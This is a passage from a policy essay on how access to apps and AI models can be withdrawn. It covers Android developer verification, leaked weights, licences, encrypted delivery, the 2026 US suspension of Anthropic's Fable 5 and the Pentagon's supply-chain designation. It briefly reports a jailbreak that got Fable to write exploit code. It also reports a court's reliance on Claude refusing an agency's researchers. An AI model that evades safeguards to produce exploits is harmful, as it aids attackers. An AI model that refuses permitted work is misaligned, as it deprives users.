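For full distribution, a developer pays $25, proves their identity with a government document, and registers each app's package name, its unique identifier on Android. The developer must also show that they hold the app's signing key. When someone installs an app on a certified device, meaning one that ships with Google's services, the device checks that a verified developer has registered it. If not, the normal installation fails. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, says more than 95% of Android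 devices outside China are certified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

Google's main reason for verifying developers' identities is that banned developers return too easily. Criminals often phone people and pressure them into installing an app that steals from their bank accounts. When Google takes down one of these apps, the criminals publish another anonymously. Google's *Frequently asked questions* argues that a verified identity makes this much harder. When Google announced the plan, it also said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than on Google Play. But Google Play both identifies developers and scans apps, so the comparison doesn't show how much identification alone would help. Criminals can also use stolen documents or pay someone else to register.

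The *Android Developer Console Terms of Service* (2025) let Google end a developer's access to the programme's new registration system if the developer breaks the terms or distributes malware or other harmful apps. The terms don't specify what happens to apps the developer has already registered, and they contain no appeal procedure. Once the rules cover every source of apps, if Google also cancelled those registrations, nobody could install the apps in the normal way from any store.

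Installed copies would probably keep working but might become less safe. Google confirms that people can't update an unregistered app already on their phone unless they use one of the exceptions below. A user who ignores the change could be left with an old version, like the Brazilian users in the earlier example.

Google allows several exceptions:

- Students and hobbyists can use a free account without an identity check, but can share their apps with only a limited number of devices. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that Google raised the limit from 20 to 50.
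- Companies can install unregistered apps on phones they manage, through their own internal store.
- Anyone can install an app from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a tool made for programmers.
- Users can go through an "advanced flow" once. They switch on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day and confirm again. They can then install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

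The restart ends any phone call with a scammer, and the day's delay gives the victim time to think. Both are sensible defences against the fraud Google describes, but they also make installing from a small independent store far less convenient, and many honest developers will lose users who don't want to wait.

Developers in sanctioned countries can't verify, because the law forbids Google to do business with them. Google doesn't run the checks on devices in comprehensively sanctioned countries, so these developers can still reach users in their own countries, but users elsewhere will need one of the exceptions to install their software.

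### Objections to the programme, and the rollout

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, objects that developers must pay Google, accept its terms and hand over identity documents even if they never use Google Play. Its claim that the change irrevocably blocks people's right to run the software they choose is overstated, since the advanced flow and the Debug Bridge remain. But the campaign points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, which it can update without updating Android itself. According to Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS*, campaigners warn that Google could restrict or remove the flow at any time. More than 318,500 people had signed a petition against the programme by the time of that article.

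F-Droid has called the plan an "existential threat", according to the campaign's German page. It builds many apps itself from their published code and signs them with its own keys, so it can't easily prove that it owns each app, and it doesn't want to claim other people's apps as its own. Some of the apps' developers are volunteers who may not want to identify themselves to Google, and others no longer maintain their apps. Anti Abuse (2026) concluded in the summer that Google had not resolved this problem. It also noted that wrongly blocked developers had no clear way to appeal, and raised the question of how long Google would keep developers' identity records.

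The rollout began more narrowly than planned. Google (2025) had planned to apply the rules to every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. The rules took effect there on 30 September, but only for apps from Google Play and the other participating stores, run by Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Apps from websites and from stores like F-Droid were exempt at first.

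In November Google announced that it would extend the programme to every country from January 2027 and to every source of apps over the following months. In its instructions, Google expects the system to be fully working by 1 March 2027, according to UA.News' *Google to begin verifying Android app developers worldwide in January 2027*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), written for Google in June, said that registered apps covered nearly all installs on Google Play and a large majority of those from elsewhere. Help Net Security reported that by November they made up over 99% of installs worldwide. This figure counts installs, so a few very popular apps can outweigh thousands of small ones. If the average user has 50 apps, the remaining 1% could amount to one unregistered app for every two users. Unregistered apps are also likely to be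 concentrated among people who use independent stores.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

Google can reach an installed app because Google's software runs on the phone. Most computers that hold a model's weights run no comparable software. A program can read the file of numbers and do the calculations without contacting the company that trained the model.

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and published the weights of two of them on Hugging Face. About a day later Microsoft took the weights down. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a check for abusive or otherwise harmful output that Microsoft required before a release. By then people had downloaded the weights, and several uploaded copies to Hugging Face under their own names. Commercial services kept running the larger model for customers well into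 2025.

Microsoft never showed that the models were dangerous, so the surviving copies may have done little harm. But a developer has little time to withdraw a model after releasing it. Microsoft reacted within about a day, which is fast for a large company, and was still too late to remove every copy.

In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people. People had used such models to make sexual images of women without their consent. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That figure includes only public copies on one site, not any that people kept on their own disks.

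Hubs can make republishing harder by comparing each new file's digest with those of files they have removed. This catches exact copies, but people routinely convert models to a lower numerical precision so that they run on cheaper computers, and the converted file has a different digest. A hub would have to compare the models' weights or test how the models behave to recognise the converted copy.

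### What ending a licence achieves

Companies that publish model weights usually attach a licence, and some of these licences can be terminated. As of 2025, Meta could terminate the Llama licence of a user who broke its terms, and the user then had to stop using the model and delete it.

Suppose Brackley had built a product on Llama and Meta terminated its licence. If Brackley kept using the model, Meta could sue for breach of contract and ask a court to order Brackley to stop. Meta could also ask hubs and cloud companies to take down Brackley's versions. Most established businesses would probably comply before being sued, because their customers and insurers would object to an unlicensed product. An anonymous user with a copy on a home computer faces much less of this pressure.

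Meta's legal position is weaker against people who never accepted the licence. Someone who downloads the weights from a stranger may have no contract with Meta, in which case Meta would have to rely on copyright. In the United States, copyright protects works by human authors, but an automatic training process produces a model's weights. As of 2025, courts had not settled whether copyright covers weights.

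Some licences can't legally be withdrawn. Microsoft released the WizardLM-2 weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and share the work if the user meets a few simple conditions. So the people who re-uploaded the weights were probably within their rights.

A licence also doesn't give the licensor the technical means to enforce it. Google's 2025 terms for Gemma, a family of models with published weights, reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google reasonably believed that someone was breaking the terms. Google could restrict a Gemma model running on its own cloud, but it had no way to remotely restrict an ordinary copy on someone's laptop.

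Confidentiality agreements have similar limits. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The customer had presumably agreed not to share it. Mistral had marked the customer's copy, which could help identify the source of a leak but did not stop people from using the model.

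### Designs that keep weights revocable

A provider that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to plan for this before it delivers any weights. There are three main designs:

| Design | What happens offline | What one extracted copy does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider hosts the model | The customer can't use it | Anyone with the copy can run the model without the provider | Normal for the leading commercial models |
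| Encrypted weights, with the key released only to approved hardware | A running model may continue, but can't restart without the key | The same | In commercial use, though not widespread |
| A licence that the software must renew | It works until the licence expires | The same, since another program can ignore the licence | Common for ordinary software; for AI chips, only proposed |

With hosting, the weights stay on servers run by the provider or a cloud company it trusts, and the customer receives only the model's answers. The provider withdraws the model by revoking the customer's keys and tokens, with the delays described earlier. The customer needs a connection to use the model and has to send its data to someone else's computer. A hospital or an army may be unwilling to do that, and the other two designs are meant partly for such customers.

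Encrypted delivery relies on confidential computing, a feature of some processors that keeps a program's memory secret even from the computer's owner. Suppose a provider wants a hospital to run its model on the hospital's own machines:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the encrypted file.
2. The hospital's processor starts the program in a protected area of memory and measures exactly which program it has loaded.
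3. The processor signs a report of this measurement with a key built in by its manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
4. The provider's key server checks the signature, the program and the hospital's current standing.
5. If all three are acceptable, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected program can read.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.

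The provider withdraws the model by setting its server to refuse further requests for the key. A program that already has the key could keep running for months if nobody restarts the machine, so the provider should also make the program request new approval every few days and erase the key if it gets none.

Parts of this design are in use. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' own premises, on Nvidia hardware that supports confidential computing. Apple lets developers encrypt the small models inside their iPhone apps, and the phone fetches the key from Apple the first time the app loads the model. After that, the app can load the model offline, so the encryption protects well against casual copying but is a weak way to revoke access. No provider appears to have publicly described using encrypted weights to take a large model away from a customer.

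In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that can defeat such protection using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between a computer's memory and its main board. On Intel's platform, the team extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to forge the report in step 3 so that the key server sends the decryption key to an unprotected program. On AMD's platform, the team recovered signing keys from software running in protected memory, so a model's decryption key might be exposed in the same way. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD don't claim to defend against physical attacks. But a customer whose access has been revoked usually owns the machine and can open it.

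Sun and colleagues studied Android apps that contained AI models and reported in 2021 that 41% of the apps didn't protect their models at all. They extracted models from 66% of the apps that did, mostly by reading the models from memory while the app was running.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of customers, because it takes only one to extract the weights and publish them. If each customer has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a year, a provider with 50 customers has about a 5% chance of a leak that year, and a provider with 1,000 customers has a 63% chance. Encrypted delivery to a few inspected data centres is therefore much safer than the same system on a thousand customers' premises.

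A renewable licence is simpler. The provider delivers the model inside a program, along with a signed file that names the customer and an expiry date. The program checks the file when it starts and at intervals afterwards, and requests a new one before the old one expires. If the provider refuses, the program stops on the expiry date.

The length of the licence determines how long a customer can work offline and how long it can keep using the model after the provider withdraws its approval. A research ship that spends three weeks at sea needs a licence of at least 21 days. If the provider withdraws approval just after a renewal, the ship can still use the model for the full 21 days. The program also needs a reliable clock, or a customer could avoid expiry by setting the computer's date back.

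On its own, this design does little to stop a customer who wants to keep the model. If the weights are in an ordinary file, the customer can load them into a free program that runs language models without checking the licence. Encrypting the weights and tying the key to the licence prevents this, but only if the hardware keeps the key secure.

Some researchers propose putting the check into the chips that run AI models. A 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues discusses "offline licensing", in which a chip does only a limited amount of work before it needs a new licence from a regulator or manufacturer. Copying a model's weights wouldn't get around this on chips that had the feature. But a company that lost its licence over one model couldn't use the same chips for anything else.

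## Withdrawal ordered by a government

A government can order a provider to withdraw access, and the provider then has to work out how to obey. A government can also stop buying from a provider it distrusts. The US government did both to Anthropic in 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like their later versions, they were one model with different safeguards against hacking, Fable for the public and Mythos for a few partners in Project Glasswing. The suspension and return went as follows:

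- 12 June: At 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.
- 26 June: The Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. There were more than 100 of them, all US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable stayed off.
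- 30 June: Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).
- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on its own services. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds that access there would follow as quickly as possible.

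Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running throughout, so a developer that had built on Fable could switch to a weaker model if it had planned for that.

### What the government feared

Commerce gave the order in an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned the second risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

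Lutnick did not explain why these two models posed the risk. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

The administration later said, according to Axios, that Amazon had warned of a jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that the rules didn't require them to. He did not describe the evaluation's findings.

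Anthropic's account is more detailed. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. By 30 June it had studied Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

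If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign spies, who could have immediately used another company's model instead. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, since the other models are publicly available. But the test covers only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic describes as better at hacking than almost any human, so officials had some reason to worry about what the next attempt to bypass them might unlock.

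Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the order, which Kessler based on the government's own assessment. However, CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which wanted its model back.

### What the fix cost

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a rate. If Brackley's customers sent Fable 500,000 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged an extra 1%, it would block 5,000 more requests a day.

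When this happens, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The answer will be somewhat worse for an ordinary bug, but the new filter may make little difference for the flaws in Amazon's report, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find them.

### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Anthropic said it made the suspension worldwide because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If Brackley's assistant had run on Fable, its requests would have reached Anthropic with Brackley's key, from Brackley's server in Virginia. They would have looked the same to Anthropic whether the person typing was a Texan, a Canadian working in Texas or a customer in Lyon.

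Serving only American companies would not have satisfied the order either. If 5% of the staff at US companies are foreign nationals, spread at random, a company with 50 employees has about an 8% chance of employing none (0.95⁵⁰). Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could also apply to internal tools and automated agents that passed prompts to the models. A foreign employee might use Fable through one of these without knowing it.

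When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a user was American, blocking them was the safer choice, because wrongly serving a foreigner could have been a crime, while wrongly blocking an American would only have annoyed a customer. A provider in that position will block everyone it can't classify, and Anthropic couldn't classify anyone. The number of people who lose access under such an order therefore depends as much on the provider's records as on the order's wording.

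In the letter of 26 June, Commerce avoided the problem by approving named organisations together with their foreign employees. Anthropic therefore needed to know only which organisation held an account, which it already knew.

### Records that would have narrowed the ban

| Record | What Anthropic would have learned | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network address and billing country | Roughly where the user is | It misses foreign nationals in the United States, and users can disguise their location |
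| A declaration by the user | What the user claims | It costs almost nothing, but anyone can lie |
| A certificate from each business customer | That only permitted staff can reach the model | The employer has to sort its staff by nationality and check every tool they use |
| Identity documents from every user | Citizenship or residence status | It is slow and expensive, and the provider then holds millions of documents that a thief might want |

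Checking documents would have been the most accurate method, but even a passport can be misleading. A French passport, for example, doesn't show whether its owner may use a controlled product, because US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. At $2 a check, checking documents for 100 million users would cost $200 million.

Certificates from employers look like a better option. US employers already have to record whether a new employee is a citizen or a permanent resident, so a company could have drawn up its list in a few days. But the order took effect immediately. Delaying it by a week for business customers might have kept Fable running for many American companies, but it would also have given any spies among their staff another week of access.

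Detailed checks make more sense for dangerous models with few customers. In December 2026 Anthropic began offering a later model, Mythos 5.2, on the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements can use it there. If Commerce restricted that model to Americans, Anthropic would have to check only a few customers, not hundreds of millions.

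### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce treated the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, which it had never done before. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software and were still on the department's website. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

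One Fable customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The controls ended 18 days after they began, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

### When the government distrusts the provider

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

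On the afternoon of 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The label is for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

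Civilian agencies acted faster than the Pentagon. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave units 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a later deadline of 30 September for ending all work that involved Anthropic.

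The department that called Anthropic dangerous kept its software longer than agencies that had made no such finding. A phase-out is sensible when people depend on a tool, and cutting soldiers off during a war could lead to deaths. But the delay weakens the claim that the threat was urgent, because a buyer that expected sabotage would want to remove the software from its most sensitive systems first.

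### How the duty reached contractors

Hegseth's announcement would have forced a company that made army boots to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Neither statute authorizes a ban that broad. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security computer systems. Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts, at every level of subcontracting.

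FASCSA works through clauses in those contracts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a contractor with these clauses may have to find out where it uses Anthropic's products for government work, report this, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to.

Suppose Brackley's assistant runs on Claude, and one of its customers writes radar software for the air force. The Pentagon's contracting officer writes to the customer, and the customer asks Brackley which models it uses. Brackley has to offer a version without Claude or lose the sale, even though it has no contract with the Pentagon and may never see the letter.

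Lawyers disagree about how much contractors must do without being told. According to Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products or certify anything until a contracting officer directs them in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as already binding. A cautious company will follow the stricter advice, so the exclusion probably spreads further than the law requires.

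The designation's effects had spread widely even before the courts ruled. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the US drug regulator, which isn't part of the military.

### Four rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

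The challenge to the FASCSA designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

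On 27 August, exactly six months after the original announcements, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misused section 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She cited, among other evidence, an email that the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying that a deal was very close. A week after her ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)), which was true because the FASCSA designation was still in force.

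On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2–1. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add something to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation in such a list must also be malicious, and the dissenting judge agreed. The majority held that the Pentagon needed to show only a reasonable concern, whatever Anthropic's intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer one agency's researchers.

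The two courts could disagree about malice because they were reading different statutes, but on free speech they reached opposite conclusions about the same events. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. That finding is hard to accept in full, because Michael wrote in his memo recommending the designation that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But the contract mattered too, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work.

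On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that this one probably will, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude the company's products from defence contracts.

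### Is a supplier that can cut you off a risk?

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology, or to attach conditions to it, can be a danger even if the supplier means no harm.

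Anthropic answered that it had no such ability. It supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, which runs it on systems where Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic would have to train a new model to alter Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies would test that model before using it. The government produced no evidence against this and eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

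The D.C. Circuit relied on forms of control other than a sudden cut-off. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and it can decline to supply the next version. Pre-deployment tests would catch many refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual battle. Any supplier can decline to sell its next version, so a rule that treats this ability as a security threat would cover almost everyone the Pentagon buys from.

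Michael made his case more bluntly on television in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, even though the military's suppliers develop weapons. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. If the Pentagon had simply wanted a different product, it could have accepted his offer.

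The dispute shows a conflict between two kinds of safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had no way to enforce its two limits on the Pentagon, because a provider can't enforce rules on a model it can't switch off. Fable, by contrast, ran where Anthropic had access to it, so Anthropic could monitor misuse, and the government could have the model switched off worldwide in an evening. A military buyer will want a model that the provider can't switch off, while a regulator worried about misuse will prefer one that the provider can monitor and shut down.

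### The European Commission's power under Article 93

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a slower route. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Any such request must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has also raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act doesn't repeat this condition for a recall, so read literally, it requires less evidence to recall a model than to ask for better safeguards. In practice, a court would probably expect more evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

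A case would normally go through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a danger.
2. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office evaluates the model and can demand access to it.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
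4. The Commission tells the provider what it intends to do and hears its objections, normally allowing at least ten working days. In an emergency it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.
5. The Commission makes its request. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the United States had followed the same timetable in June, a ten-working-day hearing period starting with the order would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce restored access for the first organisations. The European procedure would probably have produced the new classifier without a suspension, but foreign users would have kept their access under the old safeguards in the meantime.

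An order under Article 93 is also less likely to cut off access worldwide, because it concerns only the EU market and a provider can estimate a customer's location much better than their nationality. But for AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the product back from its users or disabling it, and a company can do neither once people have downloaded its published weights.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, too late for the Fable case. It does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict or recall a model, so nobody yet knows how long the steps take or how much evidence the courts will require.

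### Speed, evidence, scope and review

| | Export-control letter | Supply-chain designation | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Days for civilian agencies, six months or more for the Pentagon | Probably weeks or months, faster in an emergency |
| Evidence | None in the letter | A four-page memo, written after the public announcements | Documents and usually an evaluation, with written reasons |
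| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | First all business with military contractors, now work on Pentagon contracts | The EU market |
| Review by a court | Uncertain, because US export law excludes most of the usual challenges to agency decisions | Two courts, with opposite results | The EU's General Court can annul the decision, and it can also change a fine |

Courts may be too slow to help a developer when the government uses its fastest route to order a withdrawal. In March, Judge Lin blocked the designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the Fable order on the evening it arrived and the court had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls.

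The letter also affected companies that had not received such a letter. On 26 June, the day of the partial approval, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models to a small group of trusted partners first. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate before a release. If a company gives in to such a threat, the government issues no order that a court could review.

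Emergency orders could lapse after, say, ten days unless the department gave the provider its evidence in writing. This could protect better against mistakes while keeping most of the speed. Under such a rule, Commerce could still have acted within hours in June, but it would have had to explain by 22 June what Fable could do that the models still on sale could not.

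## Notice, appeal and restoring access

When a provider cuts Brackley off, an error code won't explain why. Brackley needs a message that lets it find the problem, warn its customers and argue back. Take the earlier case in which the provider suspects break-ins, blocks Brackley's agent at once and gives a day's notice of the rest. A usable notice might read:

> At 14:00 UTC on 3 March we blocked your agent's use of our models. Your other access ends at 14:00 UTC on 4 March. Between 26 February and 2 March, the key ending 7Q2 sent about 3,100 requests for help logging in to computers at three companies. We believe this breaks our ban on unauthorised access. You can still log in and download your files until 2 April, and we will not charge you for the models after 4 March. You may show this notice to your customers. If you had permission for this work, you can send us the contract. If you reply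 by 08:00 UTC on 4 March, a reviewer who took no part in this decision will answer before the rest of your access ends.

The dates and the last characters of the key are probably the most useful details. Brackley can use them to search its own logs and might find that one customer, a security-testing firm, sent all 3,100 requests. If the notice mentioned only "a violation of our policies", Brackley could do little more than deny it.

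The provider should send the notice to several people at Brackley and show it in Brackley's account. A single email is easy to miss, as some of DigiCert's customers found in 2024.

Brackley must also be able to reach the appeal form. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can find the form only by logging in with the banned account, so that login must keep working after all other access ends. People banned from the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that relies on other people's reports, warns that a ban may not affect access, administration, appeals and billing in the same way. The post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a good reason to mention billing in the notice.

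### Windsurf's five days

Windsurf, the coding tool that Anthropic cut off in 2025, objected mainly to how little warning it got:

- Early May 2025: Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.
- 3 June: Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.
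- 5 June: Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting customers.
- 11 July: OpenAI's deal collapsed, and Google hired Mohan.
- 14 July: Another AI company, Cognition, announced that it was buying Windsurf, and that the tool again had full access to the latest Claude models.

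The two accounts are compatible, since Mohan complained about the notice and Kaplan defended the reason. Anthropic acted because of an expected sale and did not accuse Windsurf of misconduct. The sale never happened, so Anthropic would not have needed to cut Windsurf off if it had waited for the sale to close. OpenAI waited for SpaceX to complete its purchase of Cursor, then gave 76 days' notice.

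Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with their own keys, and Windsurf had some capacity from other suppliers, though not enough. Longer notice would have let it buy more. Anthropic's shortage of computing power is the best argument for moving quickly, but outsiders can't check how severe it was.

### When a warning is dangerous

Advance notice is unsafe if the developer, or someone who has stolen its key, could use the time to do more harm or destroy evidence. A provider may also have to obey a government order that takes effect immediately.

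In these cases the provider can send the notice when it cuts off access, since the developer will see the errors anyway. If the provider hasn't finished investigating, it can state what it has suspended and promise to give reasons by a fixed time, such as the next day. If it misses that deadline, the suspension should end unless a senior member of staff renews it in writing.

Customers still need a warning, and the provider may not trust Brackley to give one. The provider could post a short public message that Brackley's assistant has lost access to the model, without accusing Brackley of anything. Customers could then switch tools without guessing whether the fault was theirs.

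Exporting data can be dangerous too. If the provider believes Brackley collected a million answers to train a rival model, letting Brackley download the stored answers would give it the training data. The provider could let Brackley download its own code and records but hold back the answers until the appeal ends. Either way, the provider should keep a copy of everything, because both sides may need it as evidence.

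### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, usually called the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, protects businesses that reach consumers through an online intermediary. Its main rule, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires an intermediary to give reasons when it restricts or suspends a business's individual goods or services. The business must receive them, in a form it can keep, by the time the restriction takes effect. If the intermediary terminates its whole service to the business, it must give reasons at least 30 days beforehand.

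The intermediary can act before the 30 days are up if the law obliges it to, if national law gives it an overriding reason to terminate, or if it can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms. A first offence doesn't qualify, however serious it is. But an app store that finds spyware in Brackley's app can suspend the app immediately, giving its reasons, and close Brackley's account 30 days later.

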